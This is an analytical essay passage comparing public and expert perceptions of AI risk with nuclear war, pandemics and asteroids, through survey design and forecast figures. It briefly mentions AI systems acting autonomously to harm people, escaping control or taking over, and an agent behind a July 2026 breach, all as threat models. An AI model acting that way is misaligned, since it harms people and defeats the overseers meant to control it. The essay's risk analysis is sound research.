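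The low rating for overall risk may partly reflect how the questionnaire described generative AI, which was as software that produces text, images and video, with ChatGPT and Gemini as examples. Respondents were comparing a tool with crimes such as phishing and identity theft, which harm somebody by definition. The only hazard with a lower risk rating was internet browsing, which people also do for their own benefit. A question about criminals cloning a relative's voice to ask for money might well have produced a rating closer to the one for phishing.

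The researchers also sorted participants into four profiles, called Vigilant Realists, Under-concerned Optimists, Anxious & Uncertain, and Concerned Bystanders. AI was the least familiar hazard in every profile, even among the Vigilant Realists, who rated their own expertise highest. The profiles are poorly separated, scoring only 0.10 on a standard measure with a maximum of 1, so their names are best treated as convenient labels. Laus Informatica, an Italian IT company that employs one of the authors, funded the study, and the paper says the company had no role in the design or analysis.

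### How the public and AI experts weigh risk against benefit

People consider more than risk when they judge a technology. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 statements describing what AI might do in the next ten years. The statements ranged from the ordinary, such as AI creating many jobs, to the more speculative, such as AI considering humans a threat. Each person rated a random 15 of them on six-point scales for how likely the development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they would find it if it came true.

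The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did, and they were more positive about them overall. In forming an overall opinion, the public gave risk half as much weight as benefit, while the experts gave it a third as much.

Different weights can produce opposite opinions even when people agree about the risks and benefits. Suppose everyone rates a development 1 point above neutral for benefit and 2.5 points above neutral for risk. The public's weights give 1 − 2.5/2 = −0.25, which is slightly negative, while the experts' weights give 1 − 2.5/3 = 0.17, which is slightly positive. More information about the development wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the two groups differ only on how much a risk should count.

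The exact weights depend on the analysis. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the same team analysed 1,100 Germans' answers to the same 71 statements and reported coefficients of 0.710 for benefit and −0.504 for risk, so risk counted for about 70% as much as benefit. Together, risk and benefit explained 96.4% of the variation in overall opinion. That figure is so high partly because the analysis compared averages for the 71 statements, a method Sjöberg objected to in older studies.

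Benefit mattered more than risk in both papers. This makes it hard to compare AI with nuclear war, pandemics or asteroids on the same scale. Hardly anyone sees benefits in an asteroid impact, so ratings of asteroids reflect the danger. When people rate AI, they may also consider its benefits, such as help with homework, which would make AI look less frightening than if they were asked only about its failures.

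Brauner and colleagues also asked how harmful each development would be to society, but dropped the question because the answers correlated so closely with those about personal risk. Their results therefore can't show whether people see some AI failures as a danger to everyone but not especially to themselves, the way many people see asteroids.

### Familiarity with a tool and familiarity with its failures

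A popular view is that people fear AI because they don't understand it. *Are the robots taking over?* (Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain, 2024) argues that a lack of education about AI is among the greatest drivers of concern about existential risk, but it includes no new survey. Two of its three authors work at Holistic AI, which has a commercial interest in people adopting AI confidently.

Some evidence supports them. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* cites a meta-analysis by Krieger and colleagues, who found that familiarity and trust lower the perceived risk of AI built for specific tasks. In Chapman University's polling, frequent users fear AI less. But *Misalignments in AI Perception* cites a study by Lee and colleagues in which people with more education, more interest in politics and more knowledge of ChatGPT tended to see greater risks in AI.

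A Dutch survey helps to explain how both can be true. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (Westerbeek, de León and van Weert, 2026) draws on answers from 3,915 people in a panel that represents the Dutch population. Respondents said on a scale from 1 to 7 whether more automated decision-making in healthcare would be helpful, risky and fairer. On average they leaned towards risky (4.82) and away from helpful (3.51) and fairer (3.10).

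People who were more familiar with AI found automated decisions more helpful (standardised effect 0.184) and fairer (0.081), but also riskier (0.068). The effect on risk is very small. Someone one standard deviation above average in familiarity would score only about a tenth of a point higher on the seven-point risk question. Still, if ignorance were the main cause of fear, people more familiar with AI should have rated the decisions as clearly less risky.

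In contrast, people who used chatbots more for health questions saw automated decisions as less risky (−0.106), more helpful and fairer. Respondents answered the survey only once, so this could mean either that using chatbots reassures people or that people who were less worried to begin with use them more. Few respondents used chatbots for health questions at all, with an average of 1.33 on a scale where 1 means never.

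The difference between familiarity and use is less puzzling given what the questions measured. Familiarity was averaged across generative AI, ChatGPT, algorithms, chatbots and deepfakes. The first four are tools or methods, but deepfakes are known mostly as a way to deceive people, so someone with a high score knows about AI and at least one way it goes wrong. The chatbot question measured only how often people use a tool, and they presumably use it because it usually works for them.

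It makes sense to separate familiarity with a product from familiarity with a failure. People know nuclear weapons almost entirely through the harm they have done or could do, and they know pandemics because they have lived through one. Most people know AI from ordinary use. Someone who has gotten good answers from a chatbot for years may have learned that it sometimes makes things up, but very little about whether a criminal could use AI to make a virus. A low unfamiliarity score for pandemics would mean that people know the failure, while the same score for AI might mean only that they know the product.

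### Control and self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a good way to think about controllability because everyone can imagine letting a car drive itself. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some judged cars with human drivers and others judged self-driving cars. The researchers then compared the risk levels that the same share of each group would accept.

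Survey respondents would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. Half of the respondents wanted the risk to be about a hundred times lower than that of current traffic. About 36,600 people died on American roads in 2025. If self-driving cars replaced every human driver there, the lower standard would allow between 7,300 and 9,200 deaths a year, and the higher one about 370.

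Loss of control is a natural explanation for why people want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers, since a passenger can't slow down in the rain as a driver can. It probably isn't the only explanation, because bus passengers have no control either and most don't demand a hundredfold improvement on human driving. The technology is also new, and many people think they drive better than average, so a car that only matched the average driver would seem worse to them than their own driving. The study measured how much safety people wanted but did not separate these reasons.

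Newer work suggests that trust matters as well. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) divides 5,255 American adults from a Pew Research Center survey into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI: Concerned Pragmatists (42.8%), Extreme Alarm (29.1%), Moderate Skeptics (17.5%) and AI Ambivalent (10.6%). The more worried a group was about AI, the more serious it considered road hazards such as speeding and drunk driving. But the groups' opinions on how AI would drive compared with people were related to their trust, not their level of worry.

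Rafe and colleagues see the link between worry about AI and worry about roads as support for Douglas and Wildavsky's view that people's fears reflect a wider outlook on life. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if some people choose the strongest answer to almost any question about a problem. Friedman's method of making people choose between two risks would help rule out this explanation.

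Control over a car is fairly simple compared with control over AI failures, because a passenger can decide not to get in. A lawyer can likewise decide not to use a chatbot, or can check its citations, but nobody can opt out of a pandemic that someone else started with the help of AI. Only companies and governments have control that matters in that case, and the standard question doesn't cover it. Similarly, an ordinary person can do almost nothing to prevent a nuclear war, but heads of government can. Friedman's respondents ranked nuclear war first and AI 69th among 100 risks for government responsibility.

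The Dutch survey gives some evidence of how much this second kind of control matters. Respondents who were confident that doctors can tell AI-made content from human work were more likely to find automated decisions helpful and fair. Westerbeek and colleagues interpret this confidence as a stand-in for human oversight. It predicted perceived fairness better than any other factor, including respondents' own knowledge of AI. Average confidence in doctors' ability was only 3.13 out of 7, so most respondents were not relying on it heavily.

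### Why a small accident can cause great alarm

Slovic and colleagues found that people see an accident as a stronger warning of worse to come when the technology is unfamiliar. They called the strength of this warning the accident's signal value. Reacting more strongly to such accidents can be perfectly reasonable.

Suppose a technology is either under good control, with a 1 in 100 chance of a minor accident each year, or under poor control, with a 1 in 10 chance. The technology is new, and people think there is a 10% probability that control is poor. Then a minor accident happens. The probability that control is poor rises to

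(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.53

One accident, perhaps with no deaths, can raise people's estimate of the probability that a technology is poorly controlled from 10% to 53%. If they have decades of experience with the technology and start at only 0.1%, the same accident raises their estimate to about 1%. People who shrug off a bus crash but worry about a reactor fault may be reasoning this way. How worried they should be still depends on whether their starting estimates were accurate.

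Much of the cost of Three Mile Island came from what people did after the accident. In 1988, Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues described how this happens, calling the process the social amplification of risk. Most people learn about an accident from others, such as reporters, scientists, officials, campaigners and friends. Each selects some details and adds an interpretation, which can make the danger seem larger or smaller. The public's reaction then has further consequences, such as lawsuits, lost sales and new rules, which can spread from one company to its whole industry.

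The framework is a useful list of things to look for but a weak tool for prediction, because it can describe either reaction after the fact. If people react strongly, society amplified the risk, and if they don't, society played it down. The word "amplification" also suggests that somebody knows the true size of the risk. Engineers had estimates for a partial meltdown, but there is no agreed estimate for a loss of control over AI to compare with the public's reaction.

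AI is unusual because many of the warnings about it came before any disaster. *Misalignments in AI Perception* cites an argument by Neri and Cozman (2019) that experts who speak publicly about existential threats can increase the public's sense of danger even when no disaster has happened. The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* is a later example of such a warning. The lack of a disaster doesn't make the experts wrong, since astronomers also warned about asteroids though none had hit a city.

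Newspaper coverage has given readers reasons for both optimism and worry about AI. The two Brauner papers cite Fast and Horvitz, who examined three decades of AI coverage in the New York Times and found more optimism than pessimism, though concern about losing control of AI grew in later years. They also cite Sanguinetti and Palomo, who compared headlines from before and after ChatGPT's launch and found that coverage became more frequent and more negative.

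The theory seems to predict a high signal value for the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. There were no reports of deaths, but few people could say what else an agent like that might do. A chatbot that invents a court case should now have a lower signal value, because people have heard of that happening before. The Italian and German ratings predate the breach, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind. A fair test requires asking the same questions before and after an incident, ideally of the same people. The Dutch survey may eventually allow this, as its panel will answer six waves of questions over three years.

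### What a full comparison would need

Friedman's survey includes all the familiar catastrophes but has only one entry for AI. The Italian survey measures dread and unfamiliarity, but none of its seven hazards has killed people on the scale of a war or a pandemic. Neither survey lists different AI failures separately. These results don't show whether people dread a pandemic made with AI more than a natural one, or whether they would rank a permanent loss of control over AI anywhere near nuclear war.

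Filling that gap would take a single questionnaire that covers nuclear war, a natural pandemic, an asteroid impact and several AI failures, such as false legal advice, a cyberattack by criminals, an engineered virus and a system that its operators can't switch off. Each entry would need a short description, with a death toll where there is one, because otherwise some people would compare human extinction with a single nuclear explosion. The questionnaire would also need separate questions about how much control an exposed person has and how much a government has. Familiarity would need one question about the technology and another about the failure.

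## Reading polls that rank AI against other catastrophes

Existing polls are much simpler than that questionnaire, and two of them can give very different impressions of the same public. In August 2025, 1,128 Americans picked up to three likely causes of human extinction for YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34%, a pandemic 26%, an asteroid 22% and AI 16%. Thirteen months later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

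The later figure is more than four times the earlier one, from about a year before, but fear of AI probably grew by much less than that. Before comparing polls like these, it helps to check how people gave their answers, which options they saw, what outcome the question named and when the interviews took place.

### How people give their answers

Suppose 100 people have fixed opinions about how likely different threats are to cause extinction. Sixty of them put the probability at 20% for nuclear war, 12% for climate change, 10% for a pandemic and 8% for AI. The other forty put it at 20% for nuclear war, 15% for AI, 10% for climate change and 8% for a pandemic. All 100 are concerned about any threat they rate above 5%.

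When a pollster asks for the single most likely cause, nobody names AI, but 40% choose it when they can pick three causes, and everyone is concerned about it when they rate each danger separately. These results differ only because of the question format.

Two American polls from April 2023 used different questions and ranked AI differently. Rethink Priorities (2023) had 2,444 people choose the one most likely cause of extinction, and 4% chose AI, which put it last of the five dangers named. YouGov had 1,000 people rate nine dangers separately. In that poll, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, and AI ranked fifth, ahead of asteroids.

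Polls can also let people answer in their own words. For *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years, and 9% mentioned AI. The table compares these polls with YouGov's from August 2025.

| How people answered | AI | Nuclear war or weapons | Nuclear figure divided by AI figure |
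|---|---|---|---|
| One choice (US, April 2023) | 4% | 42% | 10.5 |
| Three answers in their own words (Britain, summer 2024) | 9% | 42% | 4.7 |
| Up to three choices from a list (US, August 2025) | 16% | 55% | 3.4 |
| A separate rating for each danger (US, April 2023) | 46% | 66% | 1.4 |

Nuclear war is ahead of AI in every row, but its lead ranges from enormous to modest. A question that allows only one choice counts only first places, so a danger that everyone ranks second gets no votes. Separate ratings have the opposite weakness, because respondents can say they are concerned about one danger without having to be less concerned about the next. One in ten of YouGov's respondents were concerned about all nine dangers, including an alien invasion.

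When respondents can pick only a limited number of dangers, picking one can also keep them from picking another. In August 2025, 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans picked climate change, while 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans picked AI. Democrats may have picked AI less often because more of them had used a choice on climate change. Elsey and Moss suggest a similar explanation for why supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, mentioned AI more often than other British voters.

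When people rate each threat separately, the political difference is reversed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned in September 2026. Part of the reversal is probably a real change of opinion, since the two groups were almost level in 2023, at 42% and 45%. Still, a journalist could cite one poll to say that the right fears AI more and the other to say that the left does.

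The age pattern is more consistent. Adults under 30 were about twice as likely as those aged 65 or over to be concerned about AI in 2023 (60% against 30%) and to pick it from the list in 2025 (21% against 11%).

### What is on the list

When Britons chose up to three causes of extinction from a list in 2023, 17% chose AI, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023). A year later, 9% named AI when they answered in their own words, without a list. The share naming climate change was higher without the list, at 58% compared with 38%.

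Elsey and Moss point out that almost everyone in their survey gave three answers, whereas YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two on average. Most dangers should therefore have scored higher in the free-text survey, which makes AI's lower score there more telling. Elsey and Moss speculate that people may not think of AI until a list reminds them of it, or may think of it but not mention it for fear of looking silly. They also cite an earlier free-text survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, in which about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI.

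Free-text answers have their own problem, because the ranking can depend on how they are sorted. Elsey and Moss used an AI model for the first sorting and then checked it by hand. They counted nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction separately from war in general, which left climate change in first place. With all kinds of war in one category, war came first, at 75%.

The labels used in a poll also affect its results. In Ipsos' *World War III is Americans' new top apocalyptic worry*, only 2% of Americans chose "killer robots" as their chief worry from a list that included economic collapse and the end of US democracy. Allowing only one choice kept that number down, but the label probably did too. Someone who worries about an AI-designed virus or a cyberattack on the power grid might not think of either as a killer robot.

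Asking about a particular danger can draw more concern than asking about human extinction in general. In its April 2023 survey, YouGov asked about the end of the human race before mentioning any causes, and 43% were concerned. Later in the same survey, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. YouGov connects this with the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. In another YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, fewer than were concerned about AI alone in 2023.

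Other changes make little difference. Earlier that April, YouGov asked 20,810 people about AI right after a question that mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics thought this might have made people give more worried answers. The second survey dropped that mention and listed AI with eight other dangers, but 46% of people were concerned both times.

### What the question says might happen

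Rethink Priorities notes that people asked how concerned they are about an event may answer based on how probable it is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. It asked about everyday worry separately in its own survey, and 72% of Americans said they worried only a little or not at all about the negative effects of AI.

Threats can also rank differently on concern than on likelihood within the same survey. In YouGov's April 2023 ratings, 62% of respondents thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about one. AI ranked above asteroids on concern but below them on likelihood.

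A time limit also changes the answer. In the YouGov survey, which set no time limit, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. When Rethink Priorities asked about extinction from AI, 22% thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within 10 years. People asked for a numerical probability also tend to give much lower answers when the scale includes very small values.

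These differences are easy to lose in headlines. Several polls came out within about two weeks in September 2026. In one, conducted for Politico, the British research firm Public First asked Americans how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. 17% called it almost certain, 46% large or moderate and 15% small, while 7% saw no risk and the rest couldn't answer. These figures come from a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) emphasised the roughly two-thirds who saw at least a moderate risk. A headline about the 78% who saw some risk, or the 17% who thought it almost certain, would have been just as accurate.

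CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a few days later that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This is a different finding, because harming people is a much lower bar than destroying humanity, and a self-driving car that injures a pedestrian could meet it.

In 2026 AI also entered the top ten in Chapman University's survey of American fears, as a threat to politics and the economy. This is further evidence that a high rank for "AI" doesn't necessarily mean people fear extinction.

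When Quinnipiac's poll asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. So we can't assume that the 73% who were concerned about human survival all mainly fear losing control of AI. Many may have been thinking of terrorists or hostile governments. But the question made people choose, so the 52% may also be very worried about autonomous agents.

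### When the interviews took place

In January 2022, 43% of Britons polled by YouGov chose nuclear war as one of the most likely causes of extinction. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and when YouGov repeated the question, 61% chose nuclear war. The percentages for other causes hardly changed, which was possible only because people could choose up to three causes and many had chosen fewer. If they had been limited to one, the 18-point rise for nuclear war would have required an equal fall across the other answers.

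The rise had partly faded by the 2023 British poll, when nuclear war stood at 55%. That was still well above the 38% that YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most* reported in 2016.

COVID-19 had a much smaller effect. In 2016, 27% of Britons chose a pandemic, and in January 2022, nearly two years into one, 30% did. This may be because COVID-19 killed millions of people without coming near to ending humanity, so people had experience of surviving a pandemic. The invasion of Ukraine made nuclear war seem closer without showing anyone what surviving it would be like. If that is right, a disaster can make people take a hazard more seriously without making them see it as a more likely cause of extinction.

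The share of Britons who named AI as a way the world might end rose without a disaster to prompt it, from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023, after ChatGPT had become popular and the Center for AI Safety had released its statement. AI was the only danger to gain over those last 15 months. The share who expected humanity to go extinct in their lifetime stayed at around 10%, so people seem to have come to see AI as a possible cause of extinction without thinking extinction more likely.

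The most recent published wave of YouGov's American question appears to be in *The Rapture* (2025), from late September 2025. AI was at 12%, down from 16%, behind nuclear war (51%), earthquakes and volcanoes (15%) and a religious apocalypse (14%). This isn't good evidence of a real fall, because chance alone can easily produce a difference of almost four points between two samples of this size. The survey also asked about God, the Bible and the end of the world, which may have put religious endings in people's minds.

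Between that wave and the polls of September 2026 came the Hugging Face breach in July and a run of public warnings from people inside the industry. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) recounts how Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later a senior safety researcher put the probability of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. The Politico, CBS and Quinnipiac polls followed within the month, so they measured opinion at an unusually alarming moment. Some of that alarm may fade, as alarm did after the invasion of Ukraine.

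### From 16% to 73%

The two figures are 57 points apart. Other surveys give a rough idea of how much of that gap comes from the question format. Longterm Wiki's *Americans are increasingly likely to say AI will negatively affect society* summarises a mid-2025 YouGov survey in which 43% of Americans were concerned about AI causing human extinction. When YouGov asked people to choose from a list at around the same time, 16% chose AI. So about 27 points of the gap appear when people rate AI separately instead of choosing it from a list.

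The effect can be even larger. SmarterArticles reports that in an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, 53% of 1,770 adults thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Weeks earlier, 12% had picked AI as one of the three most likely causes of extinction. Someone could sincerely give both answers if they thought AI was likely to destroy humanity but three other causes were more likely.

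That leaves a gap of about 30 points between the 43% from mid-2025 and Quinnipiac's 73%. YouGov's ratings by ideology help to estimate how much of that gap is a change in opinion. If liberals, moderates and conservatives were each a third of the country, and moderates fell halfway between the other two groups, about 53% of Americans would have been concerned in September 2026. On those assumptions, concern rose by about 10 points in a year, and the other 20 points come from differences between the two pollsters and their questions.

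The wording could plausibly explain much of that. YouGov asked about AI *causing* the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten" human survival. Someone who sees a 1% chance of disaster could reasonably be concerned about the second but not the first.

None of these numbers is precise. Opinion may also have moved quickly within September, and if so, the real change was larger. YouGov could find out most simply by repeating its August 2025 question with the same list and the same limit of three. Until then, the 73% is good evidence that most Americans see AI as a possible danger to humanity, but we can't use it to judge whether AI has overtaken asteroids or pandemics, because Quinnipiac's question didn't include them.

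### Believing in a danger and putting it first

In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The interviews took place in late May and early June 2026, before the summer's incidents and warnings.

Twenty-five percent of the voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, so only about 2% both expected extinction and made AI a top issue. Around two-thirds of those who made AI a top issue did not think extinction likely, although rounding makes that fraction uncertain. They were probably thinking of jobs, children or electricity bills. A politician shouldn't assume that a voter who cares about AI is worried about extinction.

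Saying that people "don't care" is too strong, though. Voters who can name only two top issues may leave out AI because they care more about the cost of living, healthcare or something else. The extinction question, as reported, had no time limit, so some people may expect extinction centuries from now. Others may believe it is coming but doubt that any government can stop it. Rethink Priorities adds that people may worry more about losing a job because they can do something to prepare for it.

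AI looks like a much higher priority when poll respondents don't have to choose between it and other concerns. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents could call both very important, just as people can be concerned about nine causes of extinction at once.

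Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports a result between these extremes. In a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration. But "AI development" covers far more than extinction, and a concern about the next five years doesn't necessarily decide how someone votes.

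Support for action can exceed belief in the danger. In 2023, 17% of Britons picked AI as a likely cause of extinction, but 64% wanted the government to make contingency plans for it. In early 2022, YouGov found a wider gap for bees dying out, which 16% picked as a likely cause and 72% wanted plans for. Contingency plans sound cheap, and the question didn't mention anything the government would have to give up to make them.

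Priorities can also change faster than beliefs. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, compares AI with abortion in the United States. Polls had long shown that overturning Roe v. Wade would be unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. Jain expects a similar shift if people start to feel AI's effects in their own lives. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis.

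## Comparing expert probabilities across catastrophes

Expert probabilities for different catastrophes are hard to compare because experts estimate different outcomes over different periods and get their numbers in very different ways. Two people who both say "10%" about AI may disagree by a factor of ten about the same outcome over the same period. Unlike a poll result, though, an answer like 3% doesn't depend on which options were on a list.

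### The main estimates

The best-known list is in *The Precipice* (2020), where the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how likely each of several dangers was to cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. He put the risk at 1 in 10 for AI whose goals conflict with ours and 1 in 1,000,000 for an asteroid or comet. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his caveat that the numbers should show only "the right order of magnitude". In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), Ord judged that the risk from nuclear war had since risen, because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race, while the risk from climate change was falling.

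In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people debated and forecast such dangers between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT launched. Some were experts in fields such as AI or nuclear weapons. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

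*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND prepared it for the Department of Homeland Security after Congress asked for an assessment of these six hazards. RAND estimated likelihoods only "where feasible", so the report is more useful for understanding each hazard than for ranking all six by probability.

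In late 2025, 272 AI experts took part in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds that lets participants reconsider their answers. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* reports that they put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the results, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, assuming companies and governments would carry on as they were.

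The figures from September 2026 are much less formal. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, agreed with his warning and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader. He said that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, but gave no number. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) points out that people had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who were staying endorsed one.

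Critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract favourable regulation. But Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which he would be unlikely to say if he were trying to promote the company. So his estimate is probably sincere, but it could still be inaccurate.

People in the industry call the probability of doom from AI p(doom). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists estimates of about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Dario Amodei and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton said 10–20% in August 2026, but added that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gave no number, but he thinks doom from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

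| Who and when | Period | Outcome | AI | Other catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord (2020) | 100 years | Existential catastrophe | 10% | Engineered pandemic 3.3%, nuclear war 0.1%, asteroid or comet 0.0001% |
| Superforecasters (2022) | To 2100 | Human extinction | 0.38% | Nuclear war 0.074%, engineered pathogen 0.01% |
| Experts in each field (2022) | To 2100 | Human extinction | 3% | Nuclear war 0.55% |
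| RAND (2024) | Now and the next decade | Global catastrophe or extinction | Likelihood where feasible | Likelihood where feasible |
| Delphi experts (2025) | 2025–2030 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or intangible harm on a similar scale | 21.5% for the highest of 24 AI risks | Not covered |
| Hinton (August 2026) | Not stated | "Doom" | 10–20% | Not stated |
| Hubinger (September 2026) | 10 years | Death of all humans | Over 10% | Not stated |

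Ord and both tournament groups rank AI first, but they agree less about the other risks. Ord thought an engineered pandemic was about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction.

The ranking also depends on which outcome is being forecast. Superforecasters in the tournament rated AI more likely than nuclear war to cause human extinction. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, however, they gave nuclear war a 4% probability and AI about 2%.

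The Forecasting Research Institute says that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI, measured in percentage points. But the ratio of the experts' extinction estimate to the superforecasters' was nearly the same for AI (3% / 0.38% = 7.9) as for nuclear war (0.55% / 0.074% = 7.4). Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks. Part of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from different views of how often catastrophes happen in general.

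The expert group was also unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, which takes extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been the ones most interested in extinction risks.

### Converting between periods and outcomes

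Ord and Hubinger both put the risk from AI at about 10%, but Ord's estimate covers a century and Hubinger's covers a decade. If the risk were the same every year, Ord's estimate would be about 1% per decade, and Hubinger's would be about 65% per century (1 − 0.9^10).

Assuming a constant yearly risk is reasonable for asteroids but not for AI. Someone might expect most of the danger to come in the few years when AI systems first become more capable than people, and very little after that if all goes well. With that view, Hubinger could put the risk at 10% for this decade and only slightly more for the century. It's safer not to convert an AI estimate to another period unless the forecaster has said how the risk changes over time.

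The outcomes differ even more. A million deaths is 1/800 of the 800 million in the usual definition of a global catastrophe. COVID-19 killed many times more than a million people, and Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage. The Delphi experts' 21.5% is therefore compatible with a very low probability of extinction, and a headline that puts it next to Hubinger's figure would compare an event that could be no worse than a bad hurricane with the end of humanity.

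The meaning of "existential" also varies. The law behind RAND's assessment limits existential risk to human extinction, according to the definitions reproduced by AEI, an American think tank. Ord's definition is broader, so a permanent AI takeover that left most people alive would count towards his 10% but would not be existential under the law.

### What the numbers rest on

The asteroid estimate rests mostly on observed frequency. Astronomers can count craters and track objects in space, so they have evidence of how often large impacts happen even though nobody has lived through one.

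Forecasters have much less data on nuclear war. Nuclear weapons have been used in two attacks, both in 1945, and never by both sides in a war. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the probability of nuclear war from near misses and judgments about how a crisis might escalate, then use models to estimate how many people would die from the explosions and the famine afterwards. They may agree on the history and still disagree about how much luck has helped the world avoid nuclear war since 1945.

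Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI rest only on argument and judgment. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating the trend in deaths from AI would probably give a very low probability of extinction. But that trend reflects today's technology, and people are worried about future AI.

Forecasters often estimate the chance of a disaster by dividing the path to it into steps and multiplying their probabilities. Suppose extinction requires that someone builds an AI capable of it, that the AI's goals conflict with ours, that it escapes control, that it gets the means to kill everyone, and that nobody stops it in time. A forecaster who gives each step 70%, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 0.7^5, or about 17%. With 50% for each step the result is 3%, and with 30% it is 0.2%. None of these forecasters holds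 an extreme view about any single step, yet the highest result is about 70 times the lowest. The choice of steps is also a judgment, and it may leave out other routes to extinction.

Large errors don't always change a ranking. If Ord's AI estimate were 1,000 times too high, AI would still be 100 times as likely as an asteroid or comet to cause an existential catastrophe. But it would fall behind nuclear war if the estimate were more than 100 times too high and his nuclear estimate were right. We can therefore be much more confident in ranking AI above asteroids as an existential risk than in ranking it above nuclear war.

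### How a scale of small odds changed the answers

The tournament's organisers found that the way researchers ask for a probability can produce an error that large, at least with the public. They surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, many of them very low. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10,000,000). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

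Two percent is 1 in 50, so the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. If we multiply each answer by 8 billion people, the expected loss from AI extinction drops from 160 million deaths to about 270, roughly the toll of a single plane crash.

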